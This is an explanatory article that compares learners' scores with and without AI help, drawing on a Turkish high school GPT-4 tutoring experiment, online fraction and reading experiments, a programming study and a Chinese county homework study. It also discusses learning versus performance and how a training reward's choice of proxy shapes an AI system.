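# Performance With and Without AI Help as Measures of Benefit to Users

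## What do assisted and unassisted performance measure?

People use AI systems, mostly chatbots built on large language models, to study, write, program and make decisions at work. Two natural ways to assess whether such a system benefits them are to measure how well they perform while using it and how well they perform later without it. These measures can conflict, as they did in a field experiment in Turkish high schools. Students who practised mathematics with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 did better on the practice problems than students without it, but worse on the exam that followed.

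Assisted performance is how well a person does on a task while the AI system is available. Unassisted performance is how well the same person does on a comparable task after the system has gone. Neither score means much by itself. A student who solves eight problems in ten with a chatbot might have solved eight without it. Researchers therefore compare both scores with those of a control group, people who do the same tasks without ever having the AI system. Ideally chance decides who goes into which group, so that the groups start out alike on average. Each measure then becomes a difference:

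- assisted effect = average score with AI − control group's average score on the same tasks
- unassisted effect = average later score without AI − control group's average score on the same later tasks

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of this kind. In one, 585 adults solved three easy fraction problems alone and then worked through eleven more. For those eleven, 308 participants had a chatbot in a sidebar that already held each problem and its solution, and the other 277 had no AI. The researchers then removed the chatbot and gave everyone the same three final problems. The AI group had solved more of the eleven than the control group, so the assisted effect was positive. On the final three, the AI group solved 71% and the control group solved 77%, so the unassisted effect was negative, at −6 percentage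 points. This gap is modest, about a fifth of the typical spread between participants.

Since each effect can be positive or negative, there are four combinations.

| Assisted effect | Unassisted effect | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | A learner driver with a good instructor beside her drives better than a friend who is teaching himself, and she still does when both drive alone. |
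| Positive | Negative | A newcomer who follows satellite navigation reaches every address sooner than one who reads street signs, and gets lost more often once the phone battery dies. |
| Negative | Positive | A piano teacher makes a pupil play a piece slowly, one hand at a time. It sounds worse than a self-taught neighbour's version this week and better at the recital. |
| Negative | Negative | A traveller with a badly translated phrasebook makes himself understood less often than one who gets by on gestures and listening, and afterwards he remembers the wrong phrases. |

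A reversal is a positive assisted effect together with a negative unassisted effect. Either effect can also be close to zero. Reading glasses, for example, help their wearers a good deal but have an unassisted effect close to zero, because wearing them doesn't make people read worse without them later.

### Missed practice and lost skill

A negative unassisted effect can occur even when people who had AI lost no skill. The control group usually improves with practice, so people who had AI may perform worse than the control group only because the AI did the work that would have taught them something. This is forgone learning, skill that a person would have gained by practising alone but did not. It differs from deskilling, which is the loss of skill that a person already had.

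Telling the two apart takes a score from before the AI arrived. If both groups began level, then

unassisted effect = AI group's change since the start − control group's change since the start.

Suppose everyone starts at 50 points and the control group improves to 70 through practice. If the AI group ends at 60, the unassisted effect is −10, even though its members learned something. If the AI group ends at 45, the effect is −25. The control group's improvement accounts for 20 of those points, and the AI group's decline from its starting score accounts for the other 5. Only the decline suggests deskilling.

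A score below a person's earlier level suggests lost skill but does not establish it, as the fraction experiment shows. Of the participants with the chatbot, 189 reported using it mainly to get answers directly. Their solve rate on the final problems was 11 points lower than on the opening three, while the control group's rose by 1 point. They may have stopped trying, since they also skipped more problems than at the start, again by 11 points, and the whole experiment took about fifteen minutes, which is little time to forget how fractions work. The control group also skipped more, by 6 points, but did not solve fewer. The 189 had chosen for themselves how to use the chatbot, so the gap between them and the other participants could come partly from differences that existed before the experiment, and Liu and colleagues warn that this comparison is not necessarily causal.

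The distinction between losing a skill and never gaining it matters most when comparing beginners with experts. Beginners have little skill to lose, but they can miss much of the learning that comes from practice. A surgeon with twenty years of practice has little to gain from one more routine case, so the performance of a control group of such surgeons would stay roughly flat. If similar surgeons who had used AI then performed worse than the control group when working without it, the difference would be harder to attribute to missed practice. Both beginners and experts can become dependent, meaning that they perform well only while the AI system is available, and they may have lost the skill or never had it.

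### Effects with a technology and effects of it

Educational psychologists made much the same distinction long before chatbots. Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, separated effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person is working with it, from effects *of* it, which remain when the person works without it. Salomon (1998), in *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies*, later used the example of a pianist who keeps better time while a metronome ticks, which is an effect with the metronome, and whose general sense of rhythm may improve after months of this, which would be an effect of it. In these terms, the assisted effect is an effect with AI and the unassisted effect is an effect of AI. The 1991 article chiefly discusses a useful "cognitive residue", however, while an unassisted effect can also be negative.

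Salomon and colleagues thought more was worth measuring than what a person can do alone. They asked whether intelligence belongs to the individual or to the joint system of person and tool, and set out a view for each answer. Perkins (1993), in *Person-plus*, argued for the joint system. He imagined a student of medieval history with a well-organised notebook. Most theories of learning count only what is in the student's head. Perkins proposed counting the notebook too, and called the student with the notebook the "person-plus" and the student alone the "person-solo". If the student can find an idea in the notebook quickly enough, he asked, why should it matter whether the idea is inside or outside the student's head? He conceded that a notebook and a memorised fact are not fully equivalent, but held that the test should be how well the person can access and use the knowledge.

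Perkins's view implies that an unassisted test can measure the wrong thing. He complained that schools let pupils study with books and encyclopedias but examine them with little more than pencil and paper, whereas engineers design bridges with tables, drawings and design software, and nobody considers the bridges worse for it. He limited this argument by accepting that a textbook or computer program could take over a learner's decisions about what to do next only if the support was wise and the learner eventually had the chance to develop whatever decision-making the learning required. He also doubted that people use a tool well just because they have it. Students with word processors mostly used them to fix spelling and small points of style, and hardly ever to restructure a text. A good score with a tool therefore also takes some skill, which an unassisted test does not measure.

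Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to something outside the head. Perkins's smallest example is a folder left in front of the door so that its owner remembers to take it to work. A calculator takes over arithmetic, and a chatbot can take over nearly every step of writing an essay. How far offloading weakens the underlying ability is disputed. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) covered more than 500 studies in *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, and they still describe the erosion of higher-order abilities by generative AI as a hypothesis. An article from the Rotman School of Management argues that the demonstrated effects of digital technology on memory and attention were temporary. If so, a person could take the work back when needed. Cardiff University's *Digital technology and cognitive scaffolding* calls this "cognitive reloading" and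 suggests that it may be difficult because tasks such as adding two three-digit numbers in one's head demand sustained attention, which some digital technology may weaken. The article presents this as less of a concern for software for practising mathematics than for social media.

### Learning versus performance

The second older distinction, between learning and performance, comes from research on memory and motor skill. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as the relatively permanent changes in knowledge or behaviour that support long-term retention and transfer (using a skill in a new situation). Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or straight after it, and it rises and falls for temporary reasons.

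Either learning or performance can improve without the other. In an experiment by Tolman and Honzik, rats wandered a maze for days without food at the end and seemed to learn very little. On the eleventh day the experimenters began to feed them at the goal, and their errors dropped at once to about the level of rats that had received food all along. The rats had been learning the maze even though their scores had barely improved.

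The opposite case bears more directly on AI help. Rohrer and Taylor taught people to find the volumes of four differently shaped objects. One group finished all the problems for one shape before starting the next, while another did the same kinds of problem in a mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the mixed group solved more a week later. Shea and Morgan had found the same pattern when people learned to knock over small wooden barriers in set sequences. Those who practised one sequence at a time were faster in training, but those who practised the sequences in random order were faster both ten minutes and ten days later. Random practice also made people better at a sequence they had never tried. Conditions that produce more errors in practice can therefore produce more learning, and Bjork (1999) pointed out that good scores in training can mislead the learners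 themselves.

None of these people had a helper, and the experimenters changed only the order of practice, so the results cannot show how a chatbot affects learning. They do show that a practice score can mislead even when every correct answer is the learner's own. AI help adds another problem, because some of the correct answers may not be the learner's.

By these definitions, unassisted performance is not the same as learning either. A test given right after users lose access to the chatbot, as in the fraction experiment, still measures what Soderstrom and Bjork call performance. To measure learning, a researcher would wait a few days before testing or give a transfer test, which uses new problems that need the practised method, so remembering a particular answer doesn't help.

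### The assistance dilemma

Easy practice can teach less, but research on tutoring does not support the conclusion that a good helper should help as little as possible. Koedinger and Aleven, who studied computer tutors, named the underlying trade-off the "assistance dilemma" in 2007. As Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) restate it in *The Assistance Dilemma*, a student who gets too little help struggles, and a student who gets too much learns nothing because the tutor did the work.

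Too much help can hinder learning. VanLehn et al. (2007) describe an old study in which Wood and Middleton watched tutors teach small children to assemble a puzzle. The children gained most from tutors who kept adjusting their prompts to give the child just enough information to move forward. Three tutors relied almost entirely on demonstrating the whole assembly and then asking the child to repeat it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". An AI tutor makes the same mistake in answer handover, when it gives the learner the solution instead of helping the learner reach it.

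LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* places the question of how much help to give students at the centre of a long debate between advocates of direct instruction, who want more help, and advocates of discovery, who want less. It predicts that neither side will win, because the best amount depends on the goal of the lesson and on what the student already knows. An explanation may leave a beginner with nothing to practise even if it would not deprive an expert of any useful practice.

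### Rewards and proxies

In much of modern AI training, the system produces a response, a program or a person scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring responses more likely. This score is called the reward. Developers want users to be better off, but they can't measure that directly, so they have to choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Assisted and unassisted performance are two candidates.

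The choice of measure matters because training adjusts a system only towards what increases its reward. If the reward is the user's score while the system is available, a complete answer raises it at once, while a well-timed hint raises it later or not at all. The user's own skill after the session does not affect the reward, so training has no tendency to protect that skill. Macina and colleagues describe a mild version of this problem in ordinary chatbots, where rewarding each reply for its immediate helpfulness penalises questions whose value only becomes clear several turns later.

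Conversely, a reward for unassisted performance alone misses the benefit of getting a task done. If someone needs a tax form filled in correctly by tonight and doesn't want to learn tax law, the system earns credit only if he can do the next form himself. The reward is also hard to use in practice, because the score arrives late and requires a learner who will take a test. Developers who train AI tutors often get around this with a simulated student, a language model that takes the lesson and the test in place of a human. Only tests with human learners can show whether a tutor that improves the simulated student also improves a human one.

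## What did the field experiment with AI tutors in Turkish high schools find?

In autumn 2023, nearly a thousand students at one large Turkish high school practised mathematics with or without GPT-4, then all took an exam without it. Students who practised with an ordinary chat version scored higher than the control group in practice but lower in the exam. Those who used a version that gave hints and withheld answers did better still in practice, and about as well as the control group in the exam. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues reported these results in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025). Their July 2024 working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the same headline percentages, along with the averages behind them and the wording of both prompts.

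### How the experiment worked

About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part. Each had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics curriculum, including logic, probability and the equations of lines. In each session, the teacher first reviewed a topic the class had already studied and solved an example or two on the board. The students then worked through a handful of practice problems before taking an exam with books and laptops closed.

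Only the practice period differed between groups. The control group had course books and notes. The other students had these too, plus a laptop running one of two tutoring programs built on GPT-4, called GPT Base and GPT Tutor. A teacher and a staff member stayed in the room to make sure nobody opened another website.

For each exam problem, the teachers had written a practice problem that used the same idea. In one ninth-grade practice problem, Alice plays piano scales every 12 days and Bob plays violin scales every 18 days. They start on the same Tuesday, and the student has to find the weekday of their fourth joint session. Their sessions coincide every 36 days, so the fourth is 108 days after the first, or 15 weeks and three days, which makes it a Friday. The exam that followed had a similar problem about a robotics club that meets every 6 days and an astronomy club that meets every 8.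 Students who had worked out the first problem knew how to begin the second, but copying "Friday" from a screen didn't help with it. The exam therefore tested whether students could apply what they had learned to a new problem immediately after practice.

The practice problems and the exam both counted towards the students' grades, which gave them a reason to take the practice seriously but also a reason to copy correct answers.

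The experiment randomised students indirectly. The school places students in its ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class as a whole to one of three groups for all four sessions. Because they had only 52 laptops and many lessons overlapped, they used an optimisation program to find an assignment that fitted the timetable and kept the groups similar. The main analysis excludes the honours classes, which the school does not fill at random, and students who did not complete a survey on their background. That left 839 students, with 320 in the control group, 242 with GPT Base and 277 with GPT Tutor. The groups had almost identical average grades from the previous year.

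Assigning fifty whole classes provides less information than assigning a thousand students one by one, because classmates share a teacher and a room, and one noisy afternoon can lower all their scores together. Bastani and colleagues allowed for this by calculating their margins of error at the class level. They also hired master's and doctoral students from two Turkish universities to mark the papers, so that teachers' expectations of their own pupils would not affect the scores.

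### One model, two prompts

GPT Base and GPT Tutor used the same model and chat window. They differed only in the prompt, text that the model receives before the student's first message and that the student never sees.

In the prompt for GPT Base, the researchers told GPT-4 that it was ChatGPT, that its goal was to tutor a student through the problem, and that it should follow the student's instructions carefully, and then gave the text of the problem. A student who typed "what is the answer?" would still usually get a full solution, and nothing in the prompt discouraged this answer handover.

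The prompt for GPT Tutor was much longer. The researchers told GPT-4 to ask students for their work so far before helping, to give as little information as possible at first, and never to give the full solution. They also told it to confirm whether an answer was correct, and to ask for an explanation when a student got the right answer without guidance. A student who asked GPT Tutor for the answer would typically get a question back about where he was stuck.

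Teachers at the school also supplied material for each problem. One eleventh-grade exercise asks for the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. Its prompt contained the correct equation, the four steps that lead to it, and advice on likely mistakes. One likely mistake was to take the 2 in front of the x as the slope, which is 2/3. GPT-4 was instructed to warn students who did this that the equation was not yet in a form that shows the slope directly.

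GPT Tutor therefore differed from GPT Base both in withholding answers and in having the correct solution to work from. Either change could explain a difference between the two groups' scores, and the researchers' analysis of GPT-4's mistakes helps to separate their effects.

### Scores in practice and in the exam

The researchers estimated the effects with a regression, a method that compares groups while adjusting for other differences between them. In simplified form it is

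score = a + b₁ × (GPT Base) + b₂ × (GPT Tutor) + b₃ × (previous year's grades) + adjustments for session, grade level, teacher and grader + chance.

"GPT Base" equals 1 for students in the GPT Base group and 0 for everyone else, so b₁ is the effect of GPT Base relative to the control group. "GPT Tutor" is defined the same way, and b₂ is its effect relative to the control group. Both are assisted effects when the score comes from practice and unassisted effects when it comes from the exam.

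The table gives the results as a percentage of the available marks. For the two AI groups, each score is the control group's average plus the estimated effect.

| Group | Practice score | Assisted effect | Exam score | Unassisted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4 | | 32.1 | |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | +13.7 | 26.7 | −5.4 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | +36.1 | 31.7 | −0.4 |

The percentages usually quoted from this experiment are relative to the control group's scores. GPT Base's gain of 13.7 points in practice, where the control group averaged 28.4, is 48%, and its loss of 5.4 points on the exam, where the control group averaged 32.1, is 17%. GPT Tutor's gain in practice is 127%. These figures look large partly because the problems were hard (several came from university entrance exams) and the control group earned less than a third of the marks. GPT Base's exam loss is about a fifth of a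 standard deviation of the control group's scores, close to the loss that Liu and colleagues found among adults solving fraction problems.

Students with GPT Base did better than the control group in practice but worse in the exam, so a school's conclusion about whether GPT Base is better than no AI would depend on which score it used. GPT Tutor had better results than GPT Base on both measures, but the size of its benefit also depended on the measure. Its students more than doubled the control group's practice score but did no better in the exam. A large improvement in scores with AI help is therefore a sign of neither learning nor harm, since GPT Tutor raised practice scores more than GPT Base did without lowering exam scores.

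The existence of a loss is more certain than its size, estimated at 17%. The standard error of 2.2 points implies a 95% interval from a loss of about 1 point to a loss of about 10, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The estimate also depends on the method. Bastani and colleagues had committed in advance to a simple comparison of group averages, which gives a loss of 3.5 points, or 11% of the control group's score. Including the students who had skipped the background survey raises the regression estimate to 6.9 points, while adjusting for more of the students' circumstances lowers it to 4.1. All of these estimated losses are statistically significant.

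In five class sessions, the AI was not used as planned, for example because the laptops arrived late or the teacher had not realised that the class was due to have it. The researchers kept these classes in their assigned groups because dropping them could have made the groups less comparable. Excluding them barely changed the estimates. About one student in eight was absent from a typical session, but absence rates were similar in all three groups.

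GPT Base raised practice scores more for students with lower previous grades and for those with private tutors. The researchers found little other evidence that the effects differed between kinds of student. Both programs narrowed the spread of practice scores but not of exam scores.

### Why the exam scores fell

GPT Base could have harmed its users by teaching them wrong methods, or by doing work they would have learned from. Bastani and colleagues favour the second explanation and describe the students as using GPT-4 as a "crutch". They base much of their argument on the model's mistakes.

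To measure how often GPT Base was wrong, the researchers gave it each of the 57 practice problems ten times, with the question "What is the answer?", and sorted the replies by hand. Only 51% were correct. Another 42% contained logical errors, meaning the method was at least partly wrong, and 8% used a sound method but made arithmetic errors. GPT-4 failed far more often on some problems than on others, which made a further test possible.

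If GPT Base had misled its users, they should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice counterparts GPT-4 tended to get wrong. To test this, the researchers added GPT-4's error rates on each problem to the regression and let their effect differ between groups. On a practice problem that GPT-4 always solved, students with GPT Base would score an estimated 36 points above the control group, which used the textbook. On one where GPT-4 always made a logical error, they would score about 9 points below the control group. In the exam, relative to the control group, they would score only about 3 points lower on the counterpart of a problem where GPT-4 always made a logical error than on the counterpart of one it never got wrong, and this difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

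Students who had learned a wrong method from the chatbot would presumably have used it again half an hour later. The absence of a clear effect suggests that many students learned no method from the chatbot, right or wrong.

The effects of different kinds of AI error also suggest that students copied the final answer without checking the steps. Arithmetic and logical errors lowered practice scores by similar amounts. High school students know arithmetic fairly well, so if they had followed the solutions line by line, they should have caught arithmetic errors more easily than logical ones.

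This evidence is suggestive but imprecise. The margin of error around the 3 points includes an effect of 10 points. Arithmetic errors may also have carried over to the exam a little, although that estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Students with GPT Base lost 5.4 points. A rough calculation from the regression's coefficients suggests that GPT-4's mistakes, at their average rates, account for about 2 of those points, and that about 3.5 would remain even if it had made no mistakes. That remainder fits the "crutch" explanation, but on its own it is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

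The same coefficients help explain why GPT Tutor did so much better than GPT Base during practice. On problems that GPT-4 always solved, the estimated practice gains are nearly equal, at 36 points for GPT Base and 34 for GPT Tutor. Most of GPT Tutor's overall advantage in practice therefore seems to come from GPT Base's wrong answers, which GPT Tutor avoided because its prompt contained the solution. The estimated exam effects for these problems still differ, at −3.5 points for GPT Base and +2.9 for GPT Tutor, though neither estimate is precise. If they are roughly right, two tutors could produce the same assisted scores and still leave their users with different amounts of skill.

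To see how students worked with each tutor, the researchers used a clustering program to group each student's first message about each problem by meaning. With GPT Base, between half and two thirds of first messages in each session either asked for the answer or just pasted in the question. In the first session, 38% pasted the question, 29% asked for the answer, and only 8% asked for help in solving it. The proportions had hardly improved three sessions later.

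Students with GPT Tutor began similarly, with 31% pasting the question, but by the fourth session only 13% did so. The most common opening was then an attempted answer (24%), followed by a request for help working out the solution (22%). They also exchanged more messages per problem and spent about two minutes longer with the program than students with GPT Base, who spent 15.5 minutes. Perhaps they had learned that asking GPT Tutor for the answer didn't work.

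The messages alone are not proof that asking for answers caused the lower exam scores, because students chose what to type, and those who asked for answers may have differed in other ways. The comparison between GPT Base and GPT Tutor is stronger evidence because students did not choose their tutor. It also rules out the novelty or distraction of a laptop as the cause, since both groups had laptops and only the GPT Base group fell behind.

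The students took no test on the topic just before practice, so the experiment cannot show directly whether the group with GPT Base improved less than the control group (forgone learning) or got worse (deskilling). Forgone learning is much more likely. The practice period lasted at most about 40 minutes, which was enough time for the control group to improve but left the GPT Base group little time to forget what their teacher had just put on the board.

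### What the students thought they had learned

After each exam, the students filled in a short survey about how much they had learned and how well they had done. Students with GPT Base had scored lower than the control group but did not rate their learning or exam performance noticeably lower. Students with GPT Tutor had scored about the same as the control group but rated their exam performance higher, and they also considered the practice session more useful.

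Both groups thus overrated how much the AI had helped them. Students who used GPT Base did not notice that they had done worse, and those who used GPT Tutor reported a gain that did not appear in their exam scores. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, an article from the business school where several of the researchers work, even high-achieving students were too optimistic. Teachers tended to make the opposite mistake and dismiss the advantages of AI.

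These misjudgements fit Bjork's older observation that good scores in training can mislead learners. A student who has just handed in a page of mostly correct solutions has some reason to feel prepared. These students had also just sat the exam without AI, but that did not correct their impression. They did not know how the control group had done, and it is hard to judge how well one might have done otherwise from an exam on which nearly everyone loses most of the marks.

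Students also reported in the survey how many minutes of exam time they would give up for help from the AI. Out of 30 minutes, students with GPT Base offered about two more than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor offered nearly four more. This was a sensible offer for the exam itself, since the AI had raised their scores on similar problems. But students who had learned less with GPT Base still valued the tool more than students who had never used it. A developer who relied on users' ratings or their willingness to pay would not have detected the harm.

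### How far the results reach

Students took the exam straight after practice, so it measured what Soderstrom and Bjork call performance, not learning. A delay could have widened the gap, if students remember a problem they solved themselves for longer than a solution they read. It could also have closed the gap, if the control group soon forgot what it had gained or the others caught up through homework. Some later exams returned to an earlier topic, but only after students had practised it again that day, so no exam showed how much of an earlier session's practice had lasted. The experiment measured a short-term effect four times and did not track whether a loss built up over the semester. Alp Sungu, one of the lead researchers, included a delayed test in a later experiment with Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026).

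All the students attended one school, which was not typical. About three quarters had two parents with college degrees, and 62% had a private tutor. The experiment also covered only mathematics, where a problem has a definite answer that a student can copy and a grader can check. Dolan (2026) points out in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that writing has no such objective standard and might interact differently with AI. He adds that chatbots were still a novelty in 2023. Students who have had years to get used to them may use them more carefully, or may be better at getting answers out of them.

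The model was also an early one that got half the answers wrong, so its results are a poor guide to the effects of a more accurate chatbot in the same classroom. The error analysis suggests that greater accuracy would raise practice scores considerably, since wrong answers held GPT Base back there. Greater accuracy would also remove whatever part of the exam loss came from bad solutions, but it would not make students work through the problems themselves. It might even give them less reason to, because a student who has caught the chatbot in a mistake has some motive to check the next answer.

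GPT Tutor's prompt prevented nearly all of the harm, but students who used it became no better at solving problems alone than students who practiced with just a textbook. A shortage of students does not seem to explain the missing gain, since the margin of error leaves room for a benefit of only about 2 points on the exam. However, this finding is about one prompt, not AI tutoring in general. Sungu described GPT Tutor as "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering". It waited for students to ask for help, and the researchers think a more advanced system that tutored proactively might eventually produce a gain.

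## Do other studies of learners find higher scores with AI and lower scores without it?

Several do, though not all of them find both. Since the Turkish experiment, researchers have reported lower scores without AI among US adults solving fractions and reading short texts, programmers learning a new library, secondary students in a Chinese county, and US students taking a mathematics placement test for college. Most of these groups did better while they had AI, but the programmers showed no clear improvement. The results for the adults and the programmers come from short randomised experiments. The other two come from years of school and test records, in which students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the researchers had to find other comparisons.

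### Short experiments with adults

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people online in the United States for three experiments. The second, the fraction experiment with the loss of 6 percentage points, repeated an earlier one that had found a much larger loss. The third tested reading instead of arithmetic. In each experiment, the AI group could use GPT-5 in a sidebar for most of the problems, and scored higher than the control group on those problems. GPT-5 is a later OpenAI model than the one used in the Turkish school. Everyone then did the last three problems without AI.

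| Final three problems | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fraction experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second fraction experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading experiment | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Wrong answers from the chatbot may explain part of the loss in Turkey, but they cannot explain the losses in the fraction experiments, because the chatbot there had the correct solutions.

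The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues wanted to leave out people who could not do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. But the AI group could use the chatbot on those twelve, so someone who couldn't add fractions could copy three answers and stay in. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The control group therefore lost many more of its weakest members than the AI group did.

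If the AI group had lost people at the same rate as the control group, about 44 more would have left. In the worst case, where those 44 solved none of the final problems, the remaining 141 would have averaged about 75%, and there would be no gap. Most of the 44 probably solved at least one problem, so some loss in performance is likely, but this experiment alone is not enough to estimate its size.

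In the second experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by screening people on the three opening fraction problems, which everyone did alone. They dropped anyone who solved none of the three or failed the attention check, about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions that everyone had already seen, so that both groups lost a panel before the final problems.

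The gap shrank to 6 points. Fairer exclusions may explain much of the change, but everyone in this version had also practised three problems alone at the start, which could have protected the AI group a little. Among people who solved all three of those problems, the gap was 7 points (78% against 85%), although the group sizes reported for this check do not quite add up. A loss of 6 or 7 points is therefore a better estimate for fractions than 17.

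In the reading experiment, each question came with two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether video game tournaments count as sport. Participants chose how the author of one text would reply to the other. They answered five questions with or without the chatbot, then three alone. The estimate of a 13-point loss is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to almost 0.75 standard deviations, but the result makes it less likely that the effect is limited to arithmetic.

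A skipped problem counts as unsolved, and the AI group's extra skips equal about half of each gap (9 points out of 17, 3 out of 6, and 7 out of 13). In the second fraction experiment, the difference in skips was small enough that it could be due to chance. Nobody knows how many of the skipped problems people would have got right, but part of the loss may be in willingness to try. Participants were paid the same whatever they answered, so they had no financial reason to keep trying. Liu and colleagues suggest that working alone feels slower once people are used to getting answers in seconds. That feeling might wear off overnight or build up with daily use, but the researchers did not test anyone later.

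Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested something closer to learning on the job. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Trio lets a program work on one job while it waits for another, and the first task was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. Half the programmers had a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution on request. The control group had documentation and web search, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, which covered Trio's concepts, what given pieces of code do, and how to find errors in code.

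The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The chart in the same summary shows about 65% for the control group, which fits the difference of 4.15 points out of 27 that the site Engineer's Codex gives. The usual headline is that AI users scored "17% lower". This appears to mean 17 percentage points, which is about a quarter of the control group's score. If so, the relative loss is larger than the 17% in the Turkish exam.

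The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned this skill. Nobody in either group had any skill with Trio beforehand, so the assistant group's lower scores reflect less learning rather than lost skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) likewise counts a professional learning an unfamiliar library as someone whose skill is still forming.

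This was not a reversal by the usual definition, because it was unclear whether the AI helped people while they were using it. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the control group in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a later paper on coding agents, reports higher productivity and poorer understanding.

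Each group had 26 people, so a few strong programmers could shift the averages. Six people in the control group and three in the AI group got perfect scores on a short background quiz about this type of programming, though the AI group was faster in the warm-up task. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The instructions may also have encouraged copying, because Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as possible. A programmer who expects to use a library for the next year, by contrast, has a reason to slow down and learn it.

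### Homework and exams over months

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) examines what happens when students use AI however they like. The working paper, available on the National Bureau of Economic Research's conference site, covers 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of those in one county in central China. The local education bureau supplied 30 months of scores from monthly closed-book exams, as well as homework scores and completion times for many of the same students. In June 2025, the bureau asked the students whether they used generative AI and when they had started. About 80% used it by then, mostly Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

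Students chose whether to use AI, so simply comparing users with non-users could mislead. If keen students took it up first, AI users might do better in exams for reasons unrelated to AI. Strömberg and colleagues instead used a method economists call difference-in-differences. They took the change in new users' scores since the month before their first use and subtracted the change in never-users' scores over the same months.

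Suppose the new users' average score drops from 100 to 82 over six months, while the average for students who never use AI rises from 100 to 102. The estimated effect is the new users' change minus the never-users' change, or −18 − 2 = −20. Subtracting the starting scores removes any fixed difference between the groups, and subtracting the never-users' change removes the effect of anything that affected everybody, such as a harder exam.

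The remaining difference is the effect of AI only if the two groups' scores would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Nobody can check this directly, but the groups' scores moved together before the users started using AI, and differed by only about 0.2%. The groups also had similar family backgrounds and earlier exam results.

Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and their monthly exam scores 20% lower than they would otherwise have been. Their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45. The differences in scores built up over about six months, perhaps because students needed time to work out how to get their homework done with a general chatbot.

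These are percentages of the baseline mean, the average score across all students in months before they had used AI. If that average were 60 marks, a 20% fall would be 12 marks. Strömberg and colleagues point out that their result is close to the 17% loss in the Turkish exam, but the resemblance depends on the unit. In mathematics, the Chinese loss was 22% of the mean and 0.84 standard deviations. The Turkish loss was only about a fifth of a standard deviation, because scores on that very hard exam varied a lot relative to their low average. Measured against the ordinary differences between students, the Chinese loss is about four times as large. (For all subjects averaged together it is 1.4 standard deviations, partly because averages over seven to nine subjects vary less between students than scores in one.)

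Scores on the entrance exams for senior high school and college fell more slowly than scores on ordinary monthly exams. Among all AI users who took the entrance exams in June 2025, the estimated loss was 7% on both, compared with 14% and 11% for the same students on that month's ordinary exams. Among students who had started using AI at least two years earlier, the losses reached 24% on the high school entrance exam and 18% on the college entrance exam. The delay makes sense because a monthly exam covers recent lessons, while an entrance exam covers several years of them. A student who started using AI in January 2025 had already learned most of the entrance exam material.

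The evidence for these entrance exam losses is weaker. Each student takes the exam only once, so the researchers had to use an ordinary exam as the baseline and had no earlier entrance exam scores to show whether users and never-users had followed the same trend. The two-year figures also depend on the few students who had started using AI by mid-2023. Reassuringly, among students who took the college exam in 2025, future AI users and never-users had scored almost the same on the high school exam in 2022.

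All of these estimates rely on students remembering when they first used AI. Teachers told them to look up the registration dates in their apps, but the researchers could not tell whether they did. Scores did not start to fall before the reported dates, as they would have if students had commonly given dates that were too late. Dates that were too early would make the loss seem more gradual but would not change its final size.

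Some of the reported dates are nevertheless hard to believe. The earliest users in the analysis said they had started in September or October 2022, but OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until that November, and Doubao, one of the county's most popular chatbots, came out in August 2023. The estimated loss for these early users was about 25% by early 2023, compared with 16% for students who reached five months of use in June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students or teachers have since adapted, but it is odd that the loss was largest when the tools were weakest and hardest to get in China. Perhaps these students really began in December with ChatGPT, which some Chinese students reached by getting around the ban on it. If so, they would have lost a quarter of their average score within two or three months.

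The loss is also large for the amount of homework involved. Students saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5% to 6% of their study time, and their exam scores fell by 20%. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework is an especially effective kind of practice, that these students probably used AI for other schoolwork too, and that students who skip the practice may then follow less in class. These explanations are plausible, but they did not measure how much each contributed.

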